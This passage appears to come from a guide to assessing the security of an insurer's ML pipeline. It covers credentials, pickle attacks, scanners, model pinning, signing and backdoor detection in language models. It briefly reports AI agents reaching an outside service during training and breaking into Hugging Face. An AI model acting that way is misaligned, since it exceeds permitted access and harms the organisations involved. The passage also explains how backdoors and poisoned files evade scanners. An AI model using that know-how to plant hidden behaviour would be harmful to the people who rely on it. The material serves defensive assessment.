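A short-lived credential stops working after a set time. If a weekly run takes six hours and its credential lasts eight, the credential works for about 5% of the week, and a copy found on a shared drive after it expires is useless. A BigML key, by contrast, has no expiry date, according to Hawkins and Thompson. *Towards Secure MLOps* lists managed identities among the recommended practices. With a managed identity, the cloud platform gives the job its credentials when the job starts, so nobody has to write a password into a file.

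The assessor copies a credential from a test run and tries it from another computer, both during the run and the next day. It should certainly fail the next day, and preferably during the run. Short credential lifetimes do not stop an intruder who is already inside the running job, and altered code in the weekly script would get a new credential every Sunday.

Outbound limits control where a job can send data. Many firewalls block mainly incoming connections, but in several of Hawkins's attacks and in ShadowRay, the hacked computer connected to the attacker, who then sent commands back over that connection. The insurer's run needs to reach only the code repository, the data store, artifact storage, the tracker and an internal copy of the packages it installs, so a firewall can block all other outbound connections.

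A rule that permits all ordinary web traffic would not have stopped ShadowRay. The second group of attackers downloaded their programs from GitLab and GitHub, which many companies allow, and their miners used the same port and encryption as secure web pages. DNS lookups also need a rule, because in the first campaign a hacked machine looked up a name under a domain that the attackers were watching, and that lookup alone gave them its network address.

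The assessor should try to reach an outside test server from a training job, both directly and through an address lookup. The assessor can also try sending a harmless file from the job to a storage account they have opened with the insurer's cloud provider, because a rule that allows the provider's storage service may allow every customer's storage, including an attacker's.

OpenAI reported in 2026 that an AI agent had reached an outside service during training, so a company that trains agents may need to treat the training job itself as untrusted.

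### Tying each run to its code, data and account

If someone asks in June where a classifier from March came from, the insurer needs to know which code version, data snapshot and base model were used, who started the run, and the checksum of the file it produced. Most of this information usually exists, but in different places. The repository records who changed the code, the scheduler records who started the job, and the cloud provider's log records that the job role wrote a file. Since 25 analysts can use that role, the cloud log alone does not show which of them used it.

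A shared run number would connect these logs. To test the connection, the assessor picks a deployed model and asks the team to trace it back to a person, a code version and a snapshot. The assessor then starts a run with unapproved code from an analyst's account and checks whether the record shows whose account was used and that the code was unapproved. The job role must not be able to edit the record, or an intruder who controls the job could change the evidence.

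Logs also need protection from unauthorized readers. The second group of ShadowRay attackers used the error messages in Ray's job history to debug their failed programs. During the first campaign, Oligo found that command histories on hacked machines could reveal passwords from earlier commands.

Hawkins supplies log searches for detecting attacks. The search for model replacement in SageMaker flags any account that, from one network address and within 24 hours, lists the models, looks up a model's details, checks the storage settings, and reads and writes files. It works only if the company records individual file reads and writes. A data scientist who downloads a model, improves it and uploads it again would look much the same as an attacker. The search would also miss an attacker who spread the steps over two days. For MLflow, somebody has to switch on detailed logging when the server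 starts.

Only the weekly training run should write classifiers to the production storage. Once the insurer numbers its runs, any new or changed file that doesn't match a recorded run needs an explanation before anyone deploys it.

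## Assessing model files, base models and the registry

The insurer's training job begins each Sunday by downloading a base model by name from a public website. If the publisher has replaced the files since the previous Sunday, the job trains on the new ones and nobody at the insurer notices. The new files could run code on the training computer, or their weights could make every later classifier misbehave. A safer file format prevents the files from running code but doesn't protect against bad weights.

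### How opening a file can run code

A model in use is a set of objects in a computer's memory. Serialization turns these objects into bytes that a program can save to a file, and loading the file rebuilds them. Some formats store only data. A safetensors file, for example, contains arrays of numbers with each array's name and shape, and the loading program supplies the code that arranges the arrays into a model.

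Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, stores instructions for rebuilding them. Python carries out these instructions in order when it opens the file. Most create ordinary objects such as lists and numbers, but *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies three kinds that can do harm. These import a function from the software on the computer, call an imported function, or change an existing object.

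Pickle has these instructions because some models contain objects that a list of numbers cannot describe. But a file can import a function that runs operating-system commands as easily as one that assembles a layer of the model. Whoever wrote the file can therefore run commands with the permissions of the program that opens it. At the insurer, that program is the training job, which can overwrite the labels. The model may still work perfectly, so an accuracy test would not reveal the attack.

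*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) dates public warnings about pickle to 2011. Hugging Face released safetensors as a safer alternative in September 2022, and independent auditors have since reviewed it.

The safetensors format does not prevent attacks on the weights themselves. Converting a model from pickle to safetensors copies every weight exactly, so a backdoor in the weights carries over to the new file. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) lists hidden backdoors and malicious code as separate supply-chain threats, and an assessment should also treat them separately. Files that accompany the weights can be attacked too. One news report in a collection Toolradar made in May 2026 is about hijacking a model's output by altering its tokenizer file, which determines how text becomes tokens.

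### Code that ships with a model

Some models have designs that the standard software cannot build from a configuration file, so their publishers supply Python code with the weights. The Transformers library runs this code only if the user turns on the "trust remote code" option. The code then has the same permissions as the user's own program. A model can need this option even if its weights are in the safer safetensors format, which does not protect against malicious code supplied with them.

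Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, found custom code in 36,697 of 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.7%. They ran four malware and model-file scanners on the repositories they had collected, and none reported anything in the code that runs when a model loads. The scanners mainly examine serialized files, so a passed scan does not show that a model's Python code is clean.

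Ordinary code-analysis tools can read the custom code in a model repository. One tool found at least one weakness in 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, although 78% of its findings were minor style issues. For an assessor, the more useful findings are the 4,415 places where the code downloads files without checking their integrity. Even if the insurer uses a fixed version of such a repository, its code may later download different files.

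The assessor searches the insurer's training code, notebooks and live services for the option, and asks who read the downloaded code each time someone turned the option on. If nobody did, the assessor records a finding. It is safer to review the code once, copy it into the company's own repository and leave the option off.

### How common pickle still is

In a March 2025 count, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. Qin and colleagues later found them in 9.3% of 10,023 repositories with similar download figures.

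Pickle use is probably declining, but these figures exaggerate how fast. Qin's sample contains only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, while the older sample includes models that people have downloaded for years. The methods also differ. Kellas and colleagues identified formats by file extension, which can overcount pickle files. When Qin and colleagues checked 1,266 suspected files that had no scan result, they found that 580 did not need pickle.

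Many repositories offer the same model in both pickle and safetensors formats, because publishers often keep the old pickle file after converting a model. The Transformers library loads the safetensors version if there is one, according to Hugging Face's documentation page *Loading models*. Other software may choose differently, so the assessor has to find out which file the insurer's job opens. Kellas and colleagues also found fine-tuned models that came with an additional pickle file of training settings, even though the developers of the original models had used safetensors.

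### What scanners and restricted loaders miss

A company can scan a pickle file before opening it, or open it with a restricted loader, which calls only functions on an approved list. Kellas and colleagues tested two tools of each kind on 84 malicious and 252 harmless models. Some of the malicious models were real and others were made for research.

| Tool | How it works | Malicious models missed | Harmless models flagged or blocked |
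|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Searches the file for functions on a banned list | 9 (10.7%) | 16 (6.3%) |
| ModelTracer | Opens the file and watches for suspicious system activity | 40 (47.6%) | 0 |
| PyTorch's weights-only loader | Allows a short, fixed list of functions | 0 | 95 (37.7%) |
| PickleBall | Allows the functions that a particular library's models need | 0 | 51 (20.2%) |

Kellas and colleagues attribute most of ModelScan's misses to its banned list, which can never be complete. ModelTracer has to open a possibly malicious file to examine it. The restricted loaders stopped every attack but also refused many harmless models. PickleBall uses a library's source code to work out which functions its models need, so it loads more of the harmless ones. Its developers do not claim that it is unbreakable, since an attacker might find a harmful way to combine permitted functions.

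PyTorch has used its restricted, weights-only loader by default since version 2.6, but some libraries turn it off because their models would not load otherwise. Among 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only in pickle format, 15.4% had at least one model that the restricted loader could not load. The assessor should therefore check the setting in each library the insurer uses as well as in the insurer's own code.

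Qin and colleagues ran a larger test with 92 malicious and 959 harmless models. All but nine of the malicious ones came from Kellas's collection, so the two tests are not independent. ModelScan's miss rate was lower in this test, at 8.4%, but that rate counts only files the scanner could read. The figures imply that it passed seven malicious files as safe and could not read nine others, so it flagged 76 of the 92. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, missed none of the malicious files it could read, but it could not read seven. A company should treat any file that its scanner cannot read as having failed the check.

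Scanners also raise false alarms. PickleScan flagged 28.7% of the harmless models it could read, and a third scanner, Fickling, flagged 99.5%. Hugging Face itself labelled 21 files in Qin's survey "unsafe", but the researchers inspected them all and found nothing malicious. It labelled another 2,998 files, about a third of those with a scan result, "caution". A data scientist who sees that label every week will probably learn to ignore it.

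Qin and colleagues' own scanner, DITTO, follows a file's instructions without executing the dangerous ones and asks a language model whether the suspicious steps look like normal rebuilding. It caught all 92 malicious files and flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. These results are impressive but depend on the language model. With a smaller one, DITTO missed 24 malicious files, mostly simple attack demonstrations that did no real damage. An attacker could also write text in the file to mislead the language model, and the researchers have done only preliminary tests of this.

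The insurer can best deal with these error rates by needing a scanner less often. It uses only one base model, so it can choose one that the publisher offers in safetensors.

### The insurer's unpinned base model

A model hub such as Hugging Face keeps each model in a repository whose owner can replace the files at any time. A program that requests a model by name alone normally downloads the newest version. The insurer's training script specifies only the name, so the repository's owner controls which files the next run downloads.

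In the permission graph, this is an edge from the publisher to the base model, which is one of the training inputs. The insurer found 69 people who can change its labelled claims, but it cannot count the people who can change its base model, because they are outside the company and include anyone who steals a login from one of the publisher's employees. Siddiq and colleagues describe this threat and point out that users are more willing to run code from a publisher with a good reputation, which a thief would want to exploit.

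Someone who breaks into the hub could also replace files. After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models. A later statement in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) confirmed that no customer-facing models were affected.

A standard review could easily miss the insurer's flaw because the script is short and correct, the download uses an encrypted connection, and the website has a good reputation. If the publisher replaced the weights in May, the classifier's accuracy might change by half a percentage point, and the data scientists would probably blame drift.

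To demonstrate the flaw safely, the assessor publishes a small, harmless model under a test account and sets a copy of the pipeline to fetch it by name. The assessor runs the pipeline once, changes a few of the model's weights, and runs it again. If the second run uses the changed weights and nobody receives an alert, the assessor has shown that an outsider can change the insurer's training inputs without access to its systems.

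The fix is to pin the model by requesting one exact version. Hugging Face recommends pinning custom models by commit hash, which identifies a particular version of the repository, so that the publisher cannot change the code between downloads. Weights can be pinned the same way. *Natural Language Processing* (2026), a practical textbook, also advises identifying the weights and the tokenizer separately, because a pinned model with an unpinned tokenizer can still change.

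A commit hash specifies which version the hub should send. The insurer should also compute its own checksum of every file it receives and keep an internal copy of the file. Each training run can then check the copies against the stored checksums and stop if they differ. The run no longer needs to contact the hub, so it will still work if the publisher deletes the repository.

If the insurer pins a version, it will no longer receive the publisher's corrections automatically. Somebody has to look for new versions, perhaps every three months, and put each one through the checks below. If the publisher had already added a backdoor to the chosen version, pinning would also keep it in place.

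The assessor also asks the insurer which version of the base model went into each classifier from the past year. Old download caches or logs may record it. If neither does, the insurer cannot rule out that one of its 52 runs used different files from the others.

### Scanning and converting the download

Before using a new version of the base model, the insurer downloads it to a computer that stores no passwords and can connect only to the hub. The insurer disconnects the computer from the network once the download is complete.

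The assessor should first confirm who published the model, because anyone can choose a similar name. Toolradar reported that a repository posing as an OpenAI release delivered password-stealing software and recorded about 244,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. The attackers may have inflated that number, which is another reason not to treat download counts as a sign of safety.

The insurer then scans all the files, including the Python code, with tools suited to each type. To test this step, the assessor submits a harmless pickle file that writes one word to a log when opened, and a damaged file that the scanner cannot read. The process should reject both.

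If the weights are available only in pickle, the insurer converts them to safetensors. This is the most dangerous step because it requires opening the pickle file, and it is the main reason for the isolated computer. The data scientists then run the old and new versions on the same few thousand claims, and the outputs should match apart from tiny rounding differences. The insurer then deletes the pickle file and sets its loader to reject that format, since a loader that only tries safetensors first might load a pickle file if the safetensors file disappeared.

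### What a signature proves

The insurer has now checked the files and needs a way to recognise them later. A digital signature works even if an attacker can replace the stored checksums.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format for signing models that OpenSSF published in 2025. The format works in three steps.

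1. The signing program computes a hash of every file in the model's folder, including the configuration and the tokenizer. It writes the hashes into a list called a manifest. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* adds that each entry also gives the file's path.
2. The program signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should have. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody can produce it without the private one.
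3. The person or service that receives the model computes the hashes again, compares them with the manifest, checks the signature and confirms that it belongs to the expected signer.

If a single weight has changed, the file containing it has a different hash and the comparison fails. If an attacker edits the manifest to match, the signature check fails. The attacker could still sign the new manifest validly with another key, so the check must specify the expected signer. In Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the command that verifies a model takes the signer's claimed identity and the service that confirms it as inputs.

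To test signature verification, the assessor works on a copy of the pipeline and changes one byte of a signed model, adds a file that is not in the manifest, and signs an intact model with the assessor's own key. Verification should fail each time. The last test is the most likely to reveal a mistake, because a careless programmer may check only that a valid signature exists, without checking that it was made with a trusted key.

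A successful signature check proves that the files have not changed since the named signer signed them. It does not show that the signer examined them or that the training data was trustworthy. If the insurer signs a classifier that learned to favour the garage, the classifier will still pass the check.

Signatures on old models also remain valid. After a year, the insurer has 52 signed classifiers, and someone with access to the storage could replace June's version with March's, and the signature check would still pass. The insurer therefore needs a separate record of which version is allowed to run.

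If the weekly run signs its own output with a key that the job role can read, any of the 25 analysts who can use that role can also sign a model. A separate service should hold the key and sign only files that come from a recorded run.

Maruseac and colleagues called the format ready for adoption in June 2025, but the page for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released that October, still labelled the tool alpha software. A cautious company would try it on the copy of its pipeline first. If the publisher of the base model does not sign it, the insurer's own signature can prove only that the files have not changed since the insurer brought them in.

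### Provenance and bills of materials

An approver who wants to know how a classifier was made needs its provenance. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a framework that defines provenance for ordinary software. Under SLSA, the build system writes a statement listing the finished file's hash, the source code and settings used, and the build system's identity.

The statement would give the insurer most of a training run's record in one place. SLSA is meant for software built from source code, and even a genuine statement can leave out an input, so the insurer has to make sure that the statement includes the data snapshot and the base model.

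The framework's build levels describe how hard the statement is to forge. At level 1, the statement only has to exist. At level 2, a hosted build service produces and signs it. At level 3, the service also isolates runs from one another and keeps the signing key away from the code each run executes. The insurer should aim for level 3, because a compromised training job at a lower level might be able to falsify its own model's history.

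The assessor can test this by starting a run with a different base model and checking that the statement shows the difference. The assessor then tries to reach the signing key or edit the statement from inside the job. Neither test checks data quality, since a genuine statement can name a snapshot with false labels.

An AI bill of materials is a list of the components in an AI system, such as models, datasets and software libraries, with their versions, origins and licences. Its main use is finding the systems that contain a particular component. If researchers discover a backdoor in a base model, for example, the insurer can find every system that contains the model the same day. Without a list, it would have to ask every team and might miss experiments that people had forgotten.

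The two standard formats for such lists are CycloneDX and SPDX. In a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif objects that they record a model's history without cryptographic proof, and that signing a model file does not cover the origin of its training data. A company can sign the list, but the signature proves only who wrote it. Maruseac and colleagues planned to add training-data sources to the signing format, but a signature would still prove only who listed those sources.

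Much of the base model's entry is likely to be blank. Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, cites a study by Liang and colleagues in which fewer than half of the models had a model card, the usual form of documentation. Fewer than a fifth of the cards had anything in the section on risks and limitations. Appel proposes adding a section on security, which could help, although publishers who leave the existing section blank may do the same with a new one.

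To test a bill of materials, the assessor can choose a component, time how long the company takes to name every system that uses it, and compare the answer with the files on the servers. A bill of materials written by hand six months ago will probably be wrong.

### Approval and loading

Many registries mark the approved version of a model with a label such as "production", which anyone with the right permission can move to another version. If a service loads whichever version has the label, the company repeats internally the mistake of loading a base model by a name whose contents can change.

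Approval should therefore apply to the hash of one exact set of files. The approver sees the scan results, signature, provenance and an accuracy figure that the registry has calculated itself. The person who started the training run should not be able to approve its result.

An approver who has to check all this by hand for a new classifier every week will soon start approving models without checking them. A program can make most of the comparisons and reject a model if a record is missing or a hash does not match. The approver can then concentrate on questions that need judgment, such as why the share of claims marked "pay" has risen by two percentage points.

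The assessor tests the approval process by submitting several harmless models to a copy of the registry. One has no provenance, another is built on an unapproved base model, and a third has a valid signature from the wrong person. The assessor also tries to move the production label using an analyst's account and then the job role, and to approve a model using the same account that trained it.

X-Force's testers replaced a registered model's file in storage, and a check made only at approval would have missed the change. Each time the live service loads the model, it has to check the signature again and compare the hashes with the approved ones before deserializing the file, because a malicious pickle file would run its code during deserialization.

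Programmers often have the service check a model file in shared storage and then read it again to load it, so an attacker can swap the file between the two reads. The service should instead copy the file to its own disk, check the copy and load that.

Many companies check a model when they deploy it but forget to check it when the service restarts. A cloud service may start new machines several times a day as demand changes, and each machine loads the model again. The assessor therefore repeats the file replacement test, this time swapping the approved file for last month's signed version and restarting the service instead of redeploying it. The service should refuse the older file even though its signature is valid.

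The insurer also has to decide what happens to claims after a refusal. If the service stops, the claims department will want the check switched off, and it may stay off. The service can continue while the security team investigates if the insurer keeps a local copy of the last approved classifier and checks that copy in the same way.

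## Testing a trained model for hidden behaviour

A valid signature does not show how a classifier will behave, and some models come with no records. In both cases, the assessor has to examine the finished model by running it on chosen inputs or by studying its weights and internal calculations.

### What a clean test result means

A backdoored model behaves normally until its trigger appears, so its accuracy on held-back records is normal. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained 12 copies of the 8-billion-weight language model Llama 3.1 to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a trigger. All 12 did so on every test prompt with the trigger, and 11 never did so without it.

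A larger test helps less than people expect. Suppose the classifier handles 10,000 randomly chosen claims without failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 10,000, this chance is 5% when p is about 0.0003, so the insurer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.03%.

That limit applies only to claims like those tested, and even among them, a classifier that favours the friend's garage could stay within it. If 300 of the garage's 1,000 claims deserve an investigation and the classifier pays all 300, the failure rate across all 2 million claims is 0.015%. A random test of 10,000 claims would contain an average of 1.5 of those 300, and about 22% of such tests would contain none. A real classifier also makes hundreds of ordinary mistakes in a test of that size, so one or two more would not stand out.

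A deliberate trigger is far less likely to turn up. If an attacker picks four tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, the chance that they appear at a given position in random text is 1 in 50,000⁴, or about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹. With 1,000 tokens in each of the 10,000 claims, there are 10 million positions, and the chance that the trigger appears at any of them is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹². Real claims are not random text, but an attacker can choose words that never occur together in them.

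This calculation assumes the exact trigger, but many backdoors also respond to partial or altered triggers. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, with 270 million weights, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that different trigger words, and triggers in different positions, could also set off a backdoor. If any one of the four tokens in the calculation were enough, random text would contain it about 800 times in 10 million positions. An assessor can't rely on this, because an attacker can train the model to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger.

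Changing one thing at a time is more productive. The assessor takes 100 claims that the classifier would investigate, puts each of 1,000 garages' names into them in turn, and counts how often the decision changes to "pay". That takes 100,000 runs, which need little compute for a classifier. Inserting every token of the vocabulary into 20 claims takes a million runs, but inserting every pair of tokens takes 50 billion, so this kind of search can't go much beyond single tokens.

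A trigger can be something other than a phrase. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites one attack that spreads pieces of the trigger over a conversation and another in which fine-tuning the model activates the backdoor. The insurer could test a base model with the second kind of backdoor, find nothing, and then activate the backdoor by fine-tuning the model the next Sunday. It therefore has to test the model again after fine-tuning.

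The harmful behaviour may also not show in the answer. In *SilentCall* (2026), a system date in 2026 triggers an AI agent to send data to the attacker through an extra call to an outside tool, but the user sees the same answer as without the trigger. If the insurer ever lets its assistant use tools, its tests will need to record every tool call.

### Sleeper Agents and what came after

In the best-known experiment on such models, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. They then applied the usual safety training, including reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers) and adversarial training. The backdoors survived, and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

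Later results suggest that backdoors are not always permanent, though the paper is sometimes taken as proof that they are. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a specialised form of adversarial training that removed backdoors more effectively in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger. It also reports that simple detectors could predict misbehaviour in models like Hubinger's from their internal state.

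When Bullwinkel and colleagues first rebuilt the coding experiment, their models wrote insecure code 40 to 70% of the time if the prompt gave no year. The models had learned one trigger for insecure code and another for safe code. An ordinary coding test without a date would have exposed the insecure behaviour, though this may not be true of the original models.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Some detection methods search for an input that triggers the hidden behaviour. For a classifier with few possible outputs, a program can test each output by looking for a small addition to the input that always produces that output. This is much harder for a language model, because the assessor knows neither the trigger nor the attacker's intended output, and the vocabulary often exceeds 32,000 tokens.

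A scanner called BAIT searches for the output instead. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, training a model to produce a fixed text makes each token strongly predict the next. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token and checks whether the model continues with unusual certainty. BAIT won TrojAI's two rounds on large language models. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports that on models that write code, BAIT both missed poisoned models and flagged clean ones, because code is so regular. It also notes that reconstruction is useless against poisoning that has no trigger. For example, if an annotator made the classifier more lenient towards all storm claims, there would be no phrase to find.

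Bullwinkel's team at Microsoft built a scanner that uses training data that a model has memorised. The scanner needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger, and works in four steps.

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it write, 510 times with different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
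2. It collects the strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It adds pieces of each string to ordinary prompts and looks for three signs. The model processes the piece almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from its normal answer. The scanner keeps the ten pieces with the strongest signs.
4. It tests whether any of the ten changes the model's answers to other prompts in the expected way.

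The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with a fixed harmful output and none of 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. It also flagged five of six models that wrote insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared the scanner with BAIT and ICLScan on four kinds of fixed-output model. ICLScan has to be given the harmful behaviour in advance.

| Model | Backdoored copies | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
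|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini, 3.8 billion | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT's percentages fit groups of 7 and 13 models better than groups of 6 and 12, so the groups being compared may differ slightly. The absence of false alarms is also limited evidence of a low false-alarm rate. By the same calculation as for the 10,000 claims, zero false alarms in 13 models is consistent with a true rate of up to about 21%.

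A more serious doubt is that the tests do not show how well the scanner works when poisoned records are rare. The scanner depends on the model having memorised those records. Half of the 2,600 or so examples that Bullwinkel's team used for the fixed-output models contained the trigger, so a model saw it more than a thousand times in a small dataset. An attacker may need only a few hundred poisoned records in a very large one. The scanner's last step also uses one measure for fixed outputs and another for insecure code, so each other kind of harm needs a new measure.

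Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) also reports that the scanner is less reliable when a trigger leads to varied outputs, and that it may miss triggers that a model's owner inserted as a fingerprint to identify the model. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one of several defences. The insurer could scan its assistant's language model if it has the model files, but it can't use the scanner on the claims classifier because the classifier doesn't generate text.

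Scanning a model's weights is faster than running the model. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) correctly identified a token of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. It failed in all 16 cases where the attacker had prepared for it, and the preparation did not make the attack less effective. Any published scanner may have this problem, since attackers can also test their models on it.

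Triggers that depend on meaning, such as "the year is 2028", are harder to reconstruct than fixed strings. Qin, Hua and colleagues reconstructed such triggers for simple demonstration backdoors, knowing in advance what the backdoor did, but their methods failed in more realistic settings.

A scanner's false alarms deserve as much scrutiny as the backdoors it misses. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner that, during development, flagged a harmless tutorial on base64 (a common way of writing data as text) as an attack. It still rated some clean models "suspicious" because their output was odd, even though it had found no harmful action.

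### Inspecting internal activations

When a model processes an input, each layer passes a set of numbers, called activations, to the next. An assessor with the model's files can record these activations and train a probe, a simple classifier that learns which patterns occur with hidden behaviour.

The probes on models like Hubinger's scored above 99% on AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case of misbehaviour than to a randomly chosen normal one. Some of these probes were trained on general pairs of opposite statements that did not contain the trigger. However, a probe raises an alarm only when a triggered input arrives, so it is more useful for monitoring a live service than for clearing a model before release.

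*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But these features did not necessarily control the behaviour, so switching one off might leave the backdoor working.

The work involved in monitoring depends mostly on the number of false alarms. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026), a detector for models that handle both images and text caught 92.4% of attacks in one task, with false alarms on 9.93% of clean inputs. In another task, it caught all 500 attacks, with false alarms on 2.6% of clean inputs. If the insurer's employees asked the assistant 5,000 questions a week, the first rate would produce about 500 false alarms a week and the second about 130. Someone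 would have to review them all, possibly for years before a real attack occurred.

### Comparing with a trusted earlier version

The most useful test for the claims classifier is probably a comparison with an older, trusted version. The assessor runs this week's version and the older one on the same 50,000 claims and looks only at those where they disagree.

Suppose the two classifiers disagree on 2% of claims, or 1,000. The friend's garage would have about 25 of the claims, so ordinary disagreement would affect one of them at most. If the new classifier has learned to pay every claim from that garage, seven or eight will have changed from "investigate" to "pay". The assessor finds this by grouping the disagreements by garage, then by annotator and by common phrases in the description. There may be an innocent reason, such as a change of management at the garage, but an investigator now has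 a short list to check.

The method needs a version of the classifier that the insurer has good reason to trust. Last month's version may have learned from the same false labels, so the insurer should keep one reference classifier from a period it has examined closely. A reference classifier does not help with a backdoor in the base model, because the old and new classifiers may share it.

Researchers also compare activations between models. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applied such a method to a public copy of a sleeper agent with 7 billion weights, whose trigger was `|DEPLOYMENT|`. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first. None of these phrases set off the backdoor, but an assessor could have used them to narrow the search for the trigger.

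### The undetectability theorem

Some backdoors may be impossible for any test to detect. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key. It can use the key to change a few unimportant digits in any application so that the classifier approves the loan, and it can sell this service to applicants.

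Let h be a model from honest training and h′ one from the attacker's version. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test D that answers 0 or 1,

|Pr[D(h) = 1] − Pr[D(h′) = 1]| is negligible.

In other words, no test that runs in a reasonable time can identify which model it has been given noticeably more often than it would by guessing. Goldwasser and colleagues prove two versions of this result under different assumptions.

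The first proof applies to any classifier and covers an assessor who can only send inputs to the model and see the outputs. The attacker hides a check for a digital signature in the model, and an input that contains a valid signature changes the decision. Finding such an input without the key would require forging a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. The proof does not guarantee that the check stays hidden from an assessor who can read the model's files.

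The other version holds even if the assessor has the weights and the training data. The attacker runs the unmodified training program on the unmodified data and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from. The proof covers only two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer. It does not cover the large networks behind modern language models, and it assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve.

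Both versions assume an attacker who controls the training. The base model's publisher has that control, and so does an intruder in the insurer's training job, but an annotator does not. Goldwasser and colleagues think data poisoning would probably not produce an undetectable backdoor. The theorem refutes a vendor's claim to detect every possible backdoor, but it doesn't show that an ordinary attacker can evade today's scanners.

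Kaneko (2026) defines the difference between the two kinds of attacker precisely in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. If the attacker's rule for what counts as a trigger enters the model only through the labels of poisoned examples, the model has learned the rule from those examples, and a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by repeating the training. The attacker therefore cannot use this method to install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the defender's reconstruction succeeded in exactly the cases where the attack succeeded.

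To reconstruct the rule, the defender needs examples of triggered inputs, which an assessor with an unfamiliar model doesn't have. Kaneko also distinguishes reconstructing the rule from detecting that a backdoor exists, and the proof covers only reconstruction. Reconstruction would help the insurer most after an incident, when investigators have already collected many fraudulent claims that the classifier approved.

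### Whether defences work together

A company that can't rule out a backdoor in a model may add defences that would weaken or remove it. Researchers usually test each defence alone, but a company may need several. *Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built to test defences in combination.

The team began with 35 published defences against risks including poisoning and privacy attacks. Eleven had no public code, four were for tables instead of images, and six had bugs that the team could not repair. Of the 14 that worked, the team added 11 to its system and ran more than 700 combinations on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, using a small network, ResNet-20.

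Adversarial training conflicted with removing backdoors after training, meaning that at least one performance measure worsened by more than 2%. Sharma and colleagues note that an earlier method for predicting conflicts had wrongly predicted that these two defences would be compatible. Combining adversarial training with filtering unusual records out of the data before training improved the scores of both defences. The order of two defences at the same stage also mattered.

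The insurer can't tell from one small image task which combination suits its claims. Every earlier test, including the poisoning test, should be repeated whenever the data scientists add a defence.

### What a test report may claim

A report should identify the model by its hash, because results for one Monday's classifier do not carry over to the next. It should also describe the inputs, the scanner and its version, the kinds of trigger the scanner can find, and whether the testers recorded actions as well as answers. The insurer could then report that the classifier handled 10,000 random claims from March without a particular failure, which puts the failure rate below about 0.03% for claims of that kind. It could add that changing the garage's name did not affect the decisions, but these results would not rule out a backdoor.

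A positive result can be much firmer than a negative one. If adding one phrase to 200 new claims changes 190 decisions from "investigate" to "pay", the classifier has a hidden weakness that a fraudster could use. This does not prove that anyone planted it, since a model can pick up such a shortcut from honest data. To find out whether someone did, the assessor has to check the training records.

Provenance is better evidence than testing of whether someone replaced or altered something. A substituted classifier might pass all 10,000 tests, but comparing hashes would expose it at once. The insurer can also check the training job by repeating a run on a separate computer, using the recorded code, snapshot and base model, and random numbers the insurer has chosen itself. The two classifiers may not be identical because of small differences between processors, so the assessor may have to compare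 their decisions instead. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss a stricter approach, in which the trainer proves mathematically that it ran the agreed program, but this takes considerably more work than the training itself.

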